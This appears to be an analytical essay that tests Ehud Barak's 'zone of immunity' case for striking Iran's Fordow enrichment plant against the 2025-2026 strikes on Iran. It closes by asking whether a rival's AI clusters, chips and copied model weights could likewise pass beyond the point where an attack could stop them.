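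The first attempt ended in November 2010 at a Mossad building near Tel Aviv, where the generals presented their plan to the eight senior ministers who discussed such matters. Netanyahu, Barak and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, then took the security chiefs into a side room. Ashkenazi, who was still chief of staff, told them that the preparations had not "crossed the threshold of operational capability". Barak writes in Tablet that he was "fuming", because he thought Ashkenazi's professional judgement was wrong.

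Ashkenazi may have had wider reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) describes a 2010 order to raise the forces' readiness, which he and Dagan both resisted. Ashkenazi said the army was not ready, and people close to him told reporters he feared that raising the alert could itself start a war. Dagan argued that only the security cabinet could approve such a step.

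In 2011 the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, approved the plan, but the ministers did not. Dan Meridor and Benny Begin had always opposed it, and Moshe Ya'alon and the finance minister, Yuval Steinitz, now joined them, leaving at most four of the eight in favour. In the recordings Barak said that Ya'alon and Steinitz had objected to the losses Israel might suffer. Ya'alon responded in 2015, complaining of "distorted versions" of events, and Steinitz refused to discuss closed meetings.

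Barak blamed the joint exercise with the United States for the lack of a strike in 2012. He had got it moved from the spring to October so that American troops would not be in Israel during an attack, which left Israel free to act until well into September. But he said the new date turned out to be inconvenient too. Netanyahu gave a different reason in 2019, telling The New York Times that the threat "was not a bluff" and that he would have attacked if he had had a majority in the cabinet.

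Meir, a former analyst for the Israeli armed forces, also believes that the plan was real, but in *The Attack on Iran that Wasn't* he thinks American opposition stopped it. Barak's conditions for an attack included American understanding, which neither George W. Bush nor Obama would give. Meir attributes their refusal to American intelligence's judgement in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme and, by 2012, to American contacts with Iran through Oman. He writes that Israel apparently did not know about these contacts, but Sobelman has better evidence that it did. In April 2012 Israeli officials leaked news of secret American contacts with Iran, and Barak told Sobelman that Israel "knew quite a bit" about them.

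These explanations are largely compatible. Ministers who opposed a strike wanted to rely on American pressure and, if that failed, on American force, so Washington's position strengthened theirs. But Barak and Netanyahu are unreliable sources on how determined they were to strike. Each had reason to say that more timid colleagues had held him back, and Netanyahu would have found it harder to threaten Iran again if he had admitted to bluffing in 2012. Barak also had a long feud with Ashkenazi, whom he blamed for the first failure. The Jewish Chronicle's *Why did Barak leak details of Iran attack plans* notes that many people took Barak's story about Ya'alon and Steinitz, two of Netanyahu's closest ministers, as a criticism of Netanyahu.

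Sobelman leaves open the possibility that Israel never intended to attack. Israel had destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors by surprise, but Barak talked about Iran on television for months in 2011 and 2012. The Israeli military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai wrote in August 2012 that some of the alerts were meant to push the Americans and Europeans into applying more pressure. The "decision-maker" said that an American attack would become less likely if Israel gave up its own option. That gave Israel a good reason to maintain the threat whether or not it would carry it out.

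The public talk is weaker evidence of a bluff than it seems. By Barak's own tests, Israel needed some American support before it could attack, and it could not win that support by staying silent. The preparations don't settle the question either, because a military would prepare in much the same way for a real attack as for a convincing bluff. Pardo had doubts "all along" but obeyed his orders in full, and he said a prime minister may not start such a countdown just as a drill. He told Sobelman that if there was a deception, at most two people knew about it.

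Barak told Sobelman that the preparations were "all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". The evidence probably doesn't allow a firmer answer. Israel built a real option to strike, and its leaders used it to pressure Washington while they sought support for an attack. They never got a majority, so we don't know whether they would have attacked if they had.

Barak writes in his memoir that the planners expected the zone of immunity to begin in late 2012. Yet that October he told the Daily Telegraph that Israel might have to decide on a strike the following year, and that "if no one acts, we will have to contemplate action". Either he no longer believed in the date, or he was keeping up a threat that he expected to be empty by then.

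## Did Fordow turn out to be beyond reach?

Every date that Barak had given passed without an Israeli attack. When Israel finally went to war with Iran in June 2025, it left Fordow's underground halls to the United States, whose bombers put the plant out of action. Fordow was therefore beyond Israel's reach but within America's, much as the "decision-maker" had told Haaretz in August 2012. By then, however, Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium, most of which probably survived the bombing, and it was digging a new site under another mountain.

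### From the interim deal to 60 percent

Diplomacy restricted Fordow long before anyone bombed it. Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent, to dilute or convert its 20 percent uranium, and not to switch on any more centrifuges at Fordow. The full agreement of July 2015 barred Iran from enriching uranium at Fordow, or keeping any nuclear material there, for 15 years. The plant kept 1,044 of its roughly 2,700 centrifuges for research and making stable isotopes. Iran could enrich only at Natanz, to no more than 3.67 percent, and could hold only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

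These terms were close to the ones Barak had listed on CNN in April 2012. But he had wanted Fordow closed, and the agreement turned it into a research centre that Iran could convert back to enrichment. The main limits were also temporary. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the "cascade of sunset clauses" and generous sanctions relief for the agreement's lack of lasting support in the United States. Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and Joe Biden did not restore it during his presidency.

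Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. It reached 20 percent there in January 2021 and 60 percent in November 2022. In May 2025 the IAEA put Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium at more than 408 kilograms, almost 50 percent more than in February. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes almost all the work needed to make bomb material. In the earlier count of atoms, the seven uranium-235 atoms are now in a total of about 12, and only four more of the other atoms have to be removed to reach bomb grade.

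The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in June 2025 that Iran could use Fordow alone to turn the stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for nine bombs in three weeks. Iran therefore met the workable definition of the zone given earlier, because it no longer needed Natanz to make bomb material quickly. Barak had described the zone as something Iran would enter once, after which it would be too late, but Iran had moved well away from that point under the 2015 agreement and returned after the agreement broke down.

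### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June. Acting alone, it destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent, and cut the power to the much larger underground halls. It also hit the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan and workshops that made centrifuge parts, and killed leading nuclear scientists. Within days the IAEA reported signs of direct hits on Natanz's shallow underground halls.

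According to Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025), the United States and Netanyahu's own security chiefs had for decades held him back from attacking Iran. The Israeli political scientist Reuven Hazan said that "all of the chess pieces have moved." Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and had damaged Iran's air defences that October. Dagan's warning that an attack would bring a war with Hezbollah had therefore lost much of its force. Fordow was still as deep, but attacking the rest of the programme had become less risky for Israel. Barak had not allowed for this, because he had argued as if only Iran's defences would change.

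Israel still depended on the United States for Fordow, and went to war without a firm promise of help. The columnist David Ignatius, cited in Israel National News' *IAF planes leave for strike on Iran*, reported that the Trump administration approved the attack but would join only if it succeeded. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran* reports that when Israeli ministers discussed bombing oil refineries, Ron Dermer, the strategic affairs minister, warned that this might end the war before anyone had struck Fordow. Israel thus took the risk of being abandoned by the United States, which Barak had thought too great in 2012.

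The Americans joined on 22 June. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 MOPs, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. This was the first use of the MOP in war.

Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated in a leaked preliminary report that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of about two years. Ignatius's sources estimated a year or more, and said Israel's first claim of several years had been too high.

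The estimates differ partly because a programme can recover some capabilities before others. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the sites had suffered "enormous damage" and that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer operational, since they cannot tolerate strong vibration. But he also thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. A few working cascades would be far less than an industrial programme, but they might be enough to produce material for a bomb from a stock of uranium already enriched to 60 percent.

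The blog Unredacted correctly warned in 2012 that outsiders might be unable to tell how much of Fordow had survived an attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, and the agency's view of the damage at Fordow is based on satellite images and what engineers know about centrifuges.

Even the Pentagon's estimate of two years was shorter than the three to five that Israel's air force had reportedly expected from an Israeli strike in 2012, and this attack used American bombs that Israel did not have. Panetta's 2012 estimate of a year or two at best was much closer. The comparison is rough because Iran's programme was larger and more advanced by 2025. In the earlier example, where the danger has a one-in-ten chance of ending in each year gained, a two-year delay gives it a 19 percent chance of ending, which is slightly too low to justify a strike with a cost of 20. The costs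 in that example are invented, but they show how much the case for attacking depended on the longer Israeli figure.

### What happened to the uranium?

The enriched uranium was the most important thing the strikes probably left intact. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington pointed out that conventional explosives cannot destroy it (ISW, 2025). They could only bury it at Fordow and other sites and make it hard to recover. Iran claimed to have moved nuclear material out of Fordow and Natanz before the Americans struck.

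Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, based on the IAEA's figure of roughly 42 kilograms per bomb. An attacker would have had to put more than nine-tenths of it out of Iran's reach to leave less than one bomb's worth.

Accounts differ on where the uranium is now, and Iran may well have divided it between sites. The IAEA has said that about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) is likely in tunnels at Isfahan (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). The military analyst Ben-Yishai writes that American bombs buried some of the 60 percent uranium at Fordow (2026, *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*). Israel believes that part of the stock is under Pickaxe Mountain, the new site near Natanz (Yeung,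 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*).

If most of it is at Isfahan, the material that matters most is in a place the United States did not think it could destroy. An American general later told lawmakers that the June 2025 strikes had only blocked the entrances there, because the Pentagon believed MOPs could not destroy the site. This comes from a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes*.

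Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further and make a weapon from it. ISW expected the loss of so many centrifuges to make enrichment from 60 to 90 percent much slower. Ben-Yishai stresses that a relatively small number of surviving centrifuges could do it. Both can be right, since Iran might still be able to enrich the uranium for a bomb, but in months rather than days.

Nobody outside Iran can check how many centrifuges survived. Sutherland and Cleary note that the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's centrifuge production since 2021, so Iran may have had reserves before the bombing. In June 2026 the agency's board demanded access and an account of the uranium (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). In September Grossi called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*). He was still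 asking for access when he addressed the Security Council in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Joshi's case against Barak in 2012 depended on inspectors seeing a breakout in time, an assumption that was sound then but no longer holds. Kahl had warned that Iran might respond to an attack by shutting the inspectors out, and events have so far supported him. They have not shown that he was right about Iran's motives, because no public evidence establishes that its leaders have ordered a bomb since the strikes.

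### "Immune within months"

After the war of June 2025, Netanyahu told Israelis that the victory would "stand for decades". Shalev observes in *A victory ‘for decades’* that the next war began eight months later. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and the fighting resumed on 7 July after an interim agreement in June.

Officials now revived Barak's 2012 argument, though apparently not his exact phrase. They set a shorter deadline and included ballistic missiles. Netanyahu told Fox News, in remarks carried by Ynet's *Netanyahu*, that Iran had started building underground bunkers that would make its missile and nuclear programmes "immune within months". He said that waiting would have meant losing the chance to act at all. A spokeswoman for his office repeated the point that week, according to the news agency JNS.

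On 2 March Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, used a similar phrase in a different sense. He said that Iran would soon cross a "line of immunity", meaning it would have enough weapons to "hold the world hostage" (All Israel News' *Secretary Rubio*). By some estimates, he said, Iran was making over 100 missiles a month, compared with six or seven interceptors a month to shoot them down. He later told the Senate that Iran was building a "conventional shield" of missiles and drones that would "overwhelm" an attacker's defences, leaving Iran free to do as it liked with its nuclear programme (The Cipher Brief).

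Rubio's version of immunity depends on Iran's ability to retaliate, not on how deeply its sites are buried. A strike might work as well as before, but the retaliation would do too much harm to justify it. In the earlier numerical example, raising the cost of war from 20 to 50 was enough to rule out a strike that had an even chance of success. This kind of immunity can also hold against the United States, whose bombs reach deeper than Israel's but whose troops and allies are within range of Iran's missiles. It is easier to reverse, however, because an attacker can destroy launchers and build more interceptors.

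Rubio put the deadline at about a year, according to JNS's *Rubio rejects claims Trump acted against Iran for Israel’s benefit*. He said that "once they had that immunity", the Iranians would break out towards a weapon. Barak had made a similar claim about Khamenei in 2012.

When Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, declared in June 2025 that "immunity is over", he was announcing that Israel would keep attacking threats in Iran after the ceasefire (TWZ's *Israel Vows To Maintain Air Superiority Over Iran*). He was not referring to the "zone of immunity" argument.

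Critics doubted that a nuclear deadline explained the war at all. Foreign Policy's *Why Netanyahu Chose to Strike Iran Now* (2026) argues that the opportunity to strike was closing that spring because of Israeli and American politics, and that nothing suggested Iran had been close to building a weapon since the previous summer. The point about weapons does not answer Netanyahu, who was claiming that Iran would soon be safe from attack, not that it would soon have a bomb. The political explanation is harder to dismiss, because other reasons for the timing are well documented. CFR notes that mass protests in January had persuaded many in Washington and Israel that the Iranian government "needed only a nudge to collapse". A state may attack because its rival is briefly weak or because the rival will soon be strong, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is at work.

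The war also revived the old fear of entrapment. Rubio said the United States struck first to limit its losses, because it knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces. Many Americans took this to mean that Israel had forced their country into the war. But Rubio had also said that "this had to happen no matter what", and officials later said that Trump would have acted regardless of Israel because he believed Iran was negotiating in bad faith (Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026)). Both accounts could be true if Trump had already decided to attack and Israel's plans only affected the date.

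### Pickaxe Mountain

If Netanyahu's reason for the war was that Iran was moving its programme out of reach, the obvious target was Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres from Natanz. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked it in June 2025. In 2026 they hit the entrances at Natanz again. At Pickaxe Mountain, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, they destroyed only a vehicle outside the complex that probably belonged to its air defences.

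Iran began digging there in 2020, after a fire at Natanz that it blamed on sabotage. It said the new halls would replace a wrecked above-ground centrifuge assembly building. In 2009 it had justified Fordow in a similar way, citing threats to bomb Natanz. Sabotage and threats gave Iran a reason to dig deeper, though its explanations for its secret sites deserve some suspicion.

Estimates of the depth vary, as they did for Fordow. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) gives at least 80 metres. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Sutherland and Cleary it was very likely at least 100 metres, and Ben-Yishai cites a Wall Street Journal range of 100 to 135 metres. The rock is mostly granite. Acton said "there's just no way to destroy this facility", and that the best an attacker could do was try to collapse the entrances.

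It is less clear what the site contains. Ben-Yishai writes that it was empty or nearly empty in June 2025, and that Iran began secretly moving surviving centrifuges there that autumn, after clearing the entrances to its bombed tunnels. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes thousands have arrived. Asked about this in July 2026, Trump said, "They may have, we don't have it on record." Iran's foreign ministry said that no nuclear activity was taking place there.

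Satellite images show a great deal of building at the site, but they cannot settle the matter. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in September 2026 that there had been more activity that year than at any earlier point in the site's history. The analysis covered six years of images, the last from 9 August (CP24 2026). Work had moved from digging to strengthening the entrances, paving roads and probably fitting out the interior. CSIS thought the site could be meant for assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium or other work related to weapons, and judged that it was "not yet capable of enrichment work". Iran could therefore have been storing centrifuges there without running them.

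Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images were not enough and that IAEA inspectors should verify the site's purpose, but, as CSIS pointed out, his government was keeping those inspectors out. Construction also continued after the June 2026 interim agreement. *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says this work violated the agreement.

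Timing partly explains why nobody attacked Pickaxe Mountain. Kroenig argued in 2012 that a plant is easiest to deal with before it holds anything valuable. Pickaxe Mountain was at that stage in June 2025, but outsiders did not know its purpose and an attack would have destroyed little. By the summer of 2026 the case for attacking was stronger, but the site was harder to damage. Ben-Yishai thought an attack would still require proof of nuclear activity, and that the United States would first have to replenish its supply of the heavy bombs. An attacker that waits for evidence may therefore give the builders time to finish, though attacking sooner may mean bombing an empty tunnel.

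Trump threatened several times that July to strike the site, saying on the 13th, "We're going to take out Pickaxe Mountain." In early November it was still only a possible target. By then the American commentator Tucker Carlson was making the unconfirmed claim that Netanyahu had pressed Trump to consider using nuclear weapons against it. Trump said, "I don't need it" (O'Connor (2026), in *How Iran is preparing to deal with nuclear fallout*).

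The United States is trying to catch up. According to the CNN report summarised by The Jerusalem Post, it awarded a contract in September 2025 for a prototype successor to the MOP, and the Pentagon has recently studied how to strike Iran's underground sites. So the American window for a strike can widen again, but a new bomb takes years to develop and Iran can keep digging in the meantime.

### How Barak's claims fared

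Barak was mostly right that Israel could not destroy Fordow alone. The evidence is indirect, because Israel never seriously tried. But its government had wanted the plant gone for more than a decade, and when it went to war it left Fordow, the main target, to the United States, which had not fully committed to joining. Barak was wrong to extend his argument to the whole programme. In June 2025, twelve years after the window for an Israeli strike should have closed by his reckoning, Israel did great damage by itself to Natanz, Isfahan and the centrifuge workshops.

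Barak claimed in January 2012 that the United States would also lose its chance within about a year, which was false for Fordow. The blog emptywheel argued that February that a Washington Post report on Fordow's weaknesses "destroys the concept of the zone of immunity". That was closer to the truth than Barak's claim about an American attack, but it was too sweeping a rejection of the general idea, because Isfahan's tunnels were apparently too deep for the bomb used on Fordow, and Pickaxe Mountain may be as well.

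The deadline turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. If only American bombs could ever have reached Fordow's halls, Israel could not have lost the ability to destroy them in 2012, because it never had it. Israel could still attack the rest of the programme in 2025. Passing the deadline did not lead to a bomb either. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, three years after Israel was supposed to have lost its chance, and there is no public evidence that it has built a weapon since. Barak could reply that this was because Iran was never immune from the United States. That is a fair point, but it also means that Israel did not have to attack in 2012.

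Barak's argument held up best in the version he stressed first, in November 2011, when he spoke of redundancy and hidden elements and did not mention Fordow. That version was premature at the time, because Iran had two enrichment plants, both under inspection, and soon afterwards had less than one bomb's worth of usable 20 percent uranium. By 2025 it had a uranium stock large enough to survive heavy losses, in places that outsiders could not confirm. It also still had know-how, though Israel had killed some of the people who held it, and outsiders cannot measure how much was lost with them. The two attacks have so far delayed the programme without ending it, and Barak had said that a strike could do no more than that.

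None of this shows what would have happened if Israel had struck in 2012. Natanz held about four-fifths of Iran's installed centrifuges that August, in halls shallow enough for Israeli bombs to reach, so a strike could have done severe initial damage. Iran might then have rebuilt openly, hurried towards a bomb in secret as Iraq did after 1981, or drawn the United States into the war. The 2015 agreement might never have happened. But Iran had far less enriched uranium to hide than in 2025, so a strike might have gained more time than the later ones did.

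The American success at Fordow is also weak evidence about what the United States could have done in 2012 or 2013, because the Pentagon spent the years before the strike improving the MOP and studying the target. If it had used the bombs it had when Panetta admitted their shortcomings, the result might have been different, and Barak's claim about the Americans might look less mistaken.

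## Could AI clusters under construction pass a similar point?

Barak's argument depended on a strike becoming less effective the longer Israel waited. A government that fears a rival's AI programme has the same reason to hurry only if an attack on data centres would also become less effective over time. Burial is a less promising defence for a data centre than for a centrifuge plant. But an AI programme could become hard to stop by spreading over many sites, by replacing lost chips quickly, or by producing a model that its owner can copy and hide.

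### Chips, clusters and weights

Training an AI model takes a vast number of simple calculations, and AI chips do many of them at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers link the chips into a cluster to work together on one model. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, training can take more than 100,000 GPUs, and a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. Companies are planning even larger campuses, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana.

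During training, the chips repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a user. The finished model is essentially a file of these weights. Its owner still needs chips to run it, but the Modern War Institute says this takes about half as much power as a training facility uses.

Chips are therefore a little like centrifuges, and model weights are like the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce. One important difference is that weights can be copied. Whether an attack comes too late also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker may still be able to stop a rival from training a better model after losing the chance to stop it from using the model it has.

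### Can a cluster go underground?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They argue that these threats are credible partly because the most advanced data centres are too large, and give off too much heat, to bury easily.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A one-gigawatt cluster inside a mountain would produce about a gigawatt of heat while it runs, and its cooling system would have to carry that heat outside. The heat is also concentrated, because a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Rock could protect the halls, but the cluster would still depend on power and cooling equipment outside.

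In 2012, American planners hoped to disable Fordow without reaching its centrifuges. A buried cluster would probably be easier to disable this way, but its chips would survive and could run again once the owner repaired the connections. The attacker would therefore only interrupt the cluster's operation and might have to attack again.

A government that is willing to pay might still put an AI cluster underground. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) includes underground facilities among the available protections, but describes such measures as costly and unlikely to reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones or keep the power on. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is nevertheless considering underground construction for its infrastructure, including a 5-gigawatt AI project, according to Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground*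 (2026). A state might also bury only a smaller cluster, big enough to run a finished model.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The UAE's interest in burial follows an Iranian drone attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS confirmed that drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly and damaged one in Bahrain by landing nearby, Fortune (2026) reported. AWS said the strikes had caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight fires had caused more damage. It expected the recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

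Six months later, in mid-September, AWS said it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Damage to several zones had also taken its Bahrain region offline. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

Other reports from the Gulf are less certain. Iranian state media claimed a later cruise missile attack had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. The Modern War Institute reports that an attack the following month damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but it cites no confirmation from the company.

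These sites served banks, payment platforms and other customers, and nobody has suggested that they were training the most advanced AI models. But the attacks are good evidence that drones can disable a commercial data centre for more than half a year. They are weaker evidence about clusters in the United States or China. The Modern War Institute points out that sites inside large countries have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker would have to fear retaliation even if the building were just as fragile.

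AWS said that, despite the damage to the buildings, most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. The customers with permanent losses had kept something in only one place.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was also revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt project because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace a single campus of ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. Iran had similarly cited the threat of attack as a reason for building Fordow.

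### Spreading the chips over more sites

Dispersal would protect an AI programme less than a nuclear one. In the earlier example, an attacker had to destroy every enrichment site because Iran could continue with any that survived, and one might be enough to finish a bomb. Suppose an AI programme has 30 equal sites, and an attack destroys each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 30 is only about 4 percent, but on average only three survive, which leaves the programme with a tenth of its computing power. Those three would need about ten times as long for the same training run, even if they could work together perfectly.

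A large site would also be hard to hide. Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal, and a cluster needs a lot of equipment above ground if it uses as much power as a city. Iran kept Fordow secret for years partly because a plant with 3,000 centrifuges is small. Outsiders may still struggle to tell which of a rival's known clusters is training the model they fear.

Better technology could make dispersal more effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that improvements in algorithms, hardware and training across separate sites will eventually allow developers to surpass today's most advanced AI without big data centres. If so, a programme might survive in sites too small and ordinary for an attacker to identify. How soon this could happen is uncertain, and for now companies are building larger campuses.

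Attacking more sites would also mean a bigger war. Bombing one building in a nuclear-armed country is already extremely dangerous, and bombing thirty would be hard to present as a limited act. Dispersal could therefore protect a rival in the way Rubio described in 2026, by making an attack too dangerous even if it would still work.

### How fast could a rival replace its chips?

Iran needed years to build up its centrifuges, but AI companies add chips so quickly that an attack on the chips they already have may matter much less than it first appears.

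Suppose that a rival has 1 unit of computing power, that the total doubles every nine months, and that an attack destroys 90 percent of it. Suppose also that factories go on delivering exactly the chips they would have delivered anyway. Without the attack the rival would have 2^(*t*/9) units after *t* months. With it, the rival has

2^(*t*/9) − 0.9

The rival is back to 1 unit after about 8 months. Two years after the attack, it has 5.45 units instead of 6.35. That puts it only about 2 months behind, because the loss is still 0.9 units while the rival's total has grown.

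The result is very different if growth depends on the chips that survive. The rival then has

0.1 × 2^(*t*/9)

and needs about 30 months to get back to 1. It also stays 30 months behind for as long as the growth rate is the same.

The 8-month recovery fits a country that has lost its clusters but still has its suppliers, as the United States would if an attack on its data centres spared the chip factories in Taiwan. That recovery would require someone to keep paying for the chips and somewhere to put them. The 30-month recovery fits a company that buys new chips with earnings from its old ones and gets no help from its government. It also fits a rival whose enemy keeps attacking. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of every new delivery too, the rival has a tenth of its planned total at every date, which is what the formula gives.

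A rival that lost its chip supply along with its clusters could take longer still. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production was already limiting the growth of AI computing and that adding manufacturing capacity takes years. So even a rich country couldn't just order extra chips to make up for its losses. The 8-month figure counts only deliveries that were already due, so it doesn't depend on extra orders.

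That figure is probably still too low for a real attack, because chips also need buildings and electricity. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. AWS had plenty of money but had not reopened its damaged Gulf sites after six months. But it kept adding capacity elsewhere, and a country with many sites under construction could install its new chips at those sites.

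### A simulation of attacks on the United States and China

A more detailed simulation estimates how much each country could delay the other's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It starts with forecasts of how many chips each country will have and converts these into "effective" computing power, which also accounts for better methods. If a new method halves the computation a task needs, effective computing power for that task doubles. Progress in methods depends partly on chips, because researchers use them to run experiments.

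The modeller removed part of a country's computing power and measured how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing chips caused very little delay, for the reason the 8-month example shows. Attacking the factories that make the chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because most of the computing power a country will use in the coming years has not been built yet.

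But an attack on the factories worked well only if it came early. By the time powerful models had given clear evidence of danger, the country already had most of the chips it needed. Attacking both clusters and factories did not raise the peak delay much, but it remained useful until later. The longest delays came when the attacker destroyed 90 percent of the existing chips and then 90 percent of the new ones each month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The modeller suggests that such attacks in general would gain about one to five years.

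These delays would require attacks on several dozen sites. Attacking earlier would reduce the number of sites, but the attacker would have less reason to believe the danger was real. Barak's argument had the same problem in 2012.

The country under attack could also pool its surviving chips. In the simulation, its government can give nine-tenths of them to the leading company, which uses them all for research. Suppose this company had 20 percent of the country's computing power before the attack and spent 37 percent of that on serving customers, the modeller's starting assumption. Its research then used 12.6 percent of the national total. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the country's chips, pooling gives the company 9 percent of the original total for research, so its research loses less than a third of its computing power.

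In the simulation, pooling companies' chips nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on clusters and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, pooling could leave the leading company with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. A government might not take over private companies' chips in peacetime, but it would have a strong reason to do so after an attack.

The exact number of years is not very reliable. The simulation depends on a forecast that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which makes chips matter less towards the end. If methods improve more slowly, losing the chips would cause a longer delay. The simulation also assumes that the country keeps building at the planned pace, though private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy was bombing. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable, because it follows mainly from how fast the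 stock of chips is growing.

The United States and China would also have different windows for an attack. The modeller puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14 percent, falling to 9 percent by the time of an attack. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with a military less able to fight far from home. It also depends on imported Nvidia chips, so attacking the chip factories would reduce its own supply. Like Israel in 2012, China would have more reason than the United States to fear being left behind, but less ability to act.

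### Copying the weights and keeping the methods

An attack on a cluster achieves the least once training is over, because the trained model can survive elsewhere. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because current models are files of weights. A model's owner can copy those files far more easily than a thief can, and can store the copies anywhere.

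An attack on a uranium stockpile could succeed by destroying most of it, but an attack on a model's weights would have to destroy every complete copy, because the rival could duplicate any that survived. The attacker could still limit how much the rival uses the model by destroying the chips that run it. That might matter a great deal if the danger came from running huge numbers of copies at once, and much less if a single small cluster were enough to do the harm.

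An attack during training would do more harm, but developers normally save the weights at intervals. If a saved version survives elsewhere, they can resume training from it once they have enough chips, and lose only the work done since that save.

Methods are also hard to destroy. Researchers remember what they have learned and can copy their code, much as Iran's scientists kept their knowledge after the bombing. If better methods every year halved the computation needed for a given result, the surviving tenth of the chips could do the work of the original stock after about 3.3 years, without any new chips. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that threats of sabotage are therefore likely to slow AI but not to stop it permanently.

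This reasoning is about reaching a fixed level of capability. A state that only wanted to stay ahead might gain more from an attack, since its own researchers would also be improving their methods and would still have all their chips. But it would keep that lead only if the rival did not attack in return.

### Is there a window?

The window for attacking the chip supply is much like the one Barak described. If an attack stopped deliveries for two years, a rival that still needed more chips could lose the full two years, while one that already had enough would lose almost no time. The window closes as the chips arrive, probably before anyone can be sure what they will produce.

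An attack on the clusters alone has almost the opposite timing. In the example where factories keep delivering, destroying 90 percent of the rival's chips now delays it by only about 1 month if it needs ten times its current computing power to train the model the attacker fears. The delay is about 5 months if it needs twice its current power, and about 8 months if it already has exactly enough and is about to begin. An attacker that can hit only clusters therefore has a reason to wait and use the time to learn whether the danger is real. That reason would be weaker if the rival was making its sites much harder to hit in the meantime by dispersing and burying them.

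Waiting is safe only if the attacker notices the last stage before it is over. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They are responding to David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, a state could finish before anyone responded. That would be the kind of immunity through speed that Joshi thought Iran was far from achieving. Once the state has trained the model, stored copies in several places and kept enough chips to run it, destroying the original cluster no longer removes the threat.

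So an AI programme could pass a point like the one Barak described, but for different reasons. A heavier bomb may break through thicker rock, but it would not eliminate copied weights or methods that researchers already know.

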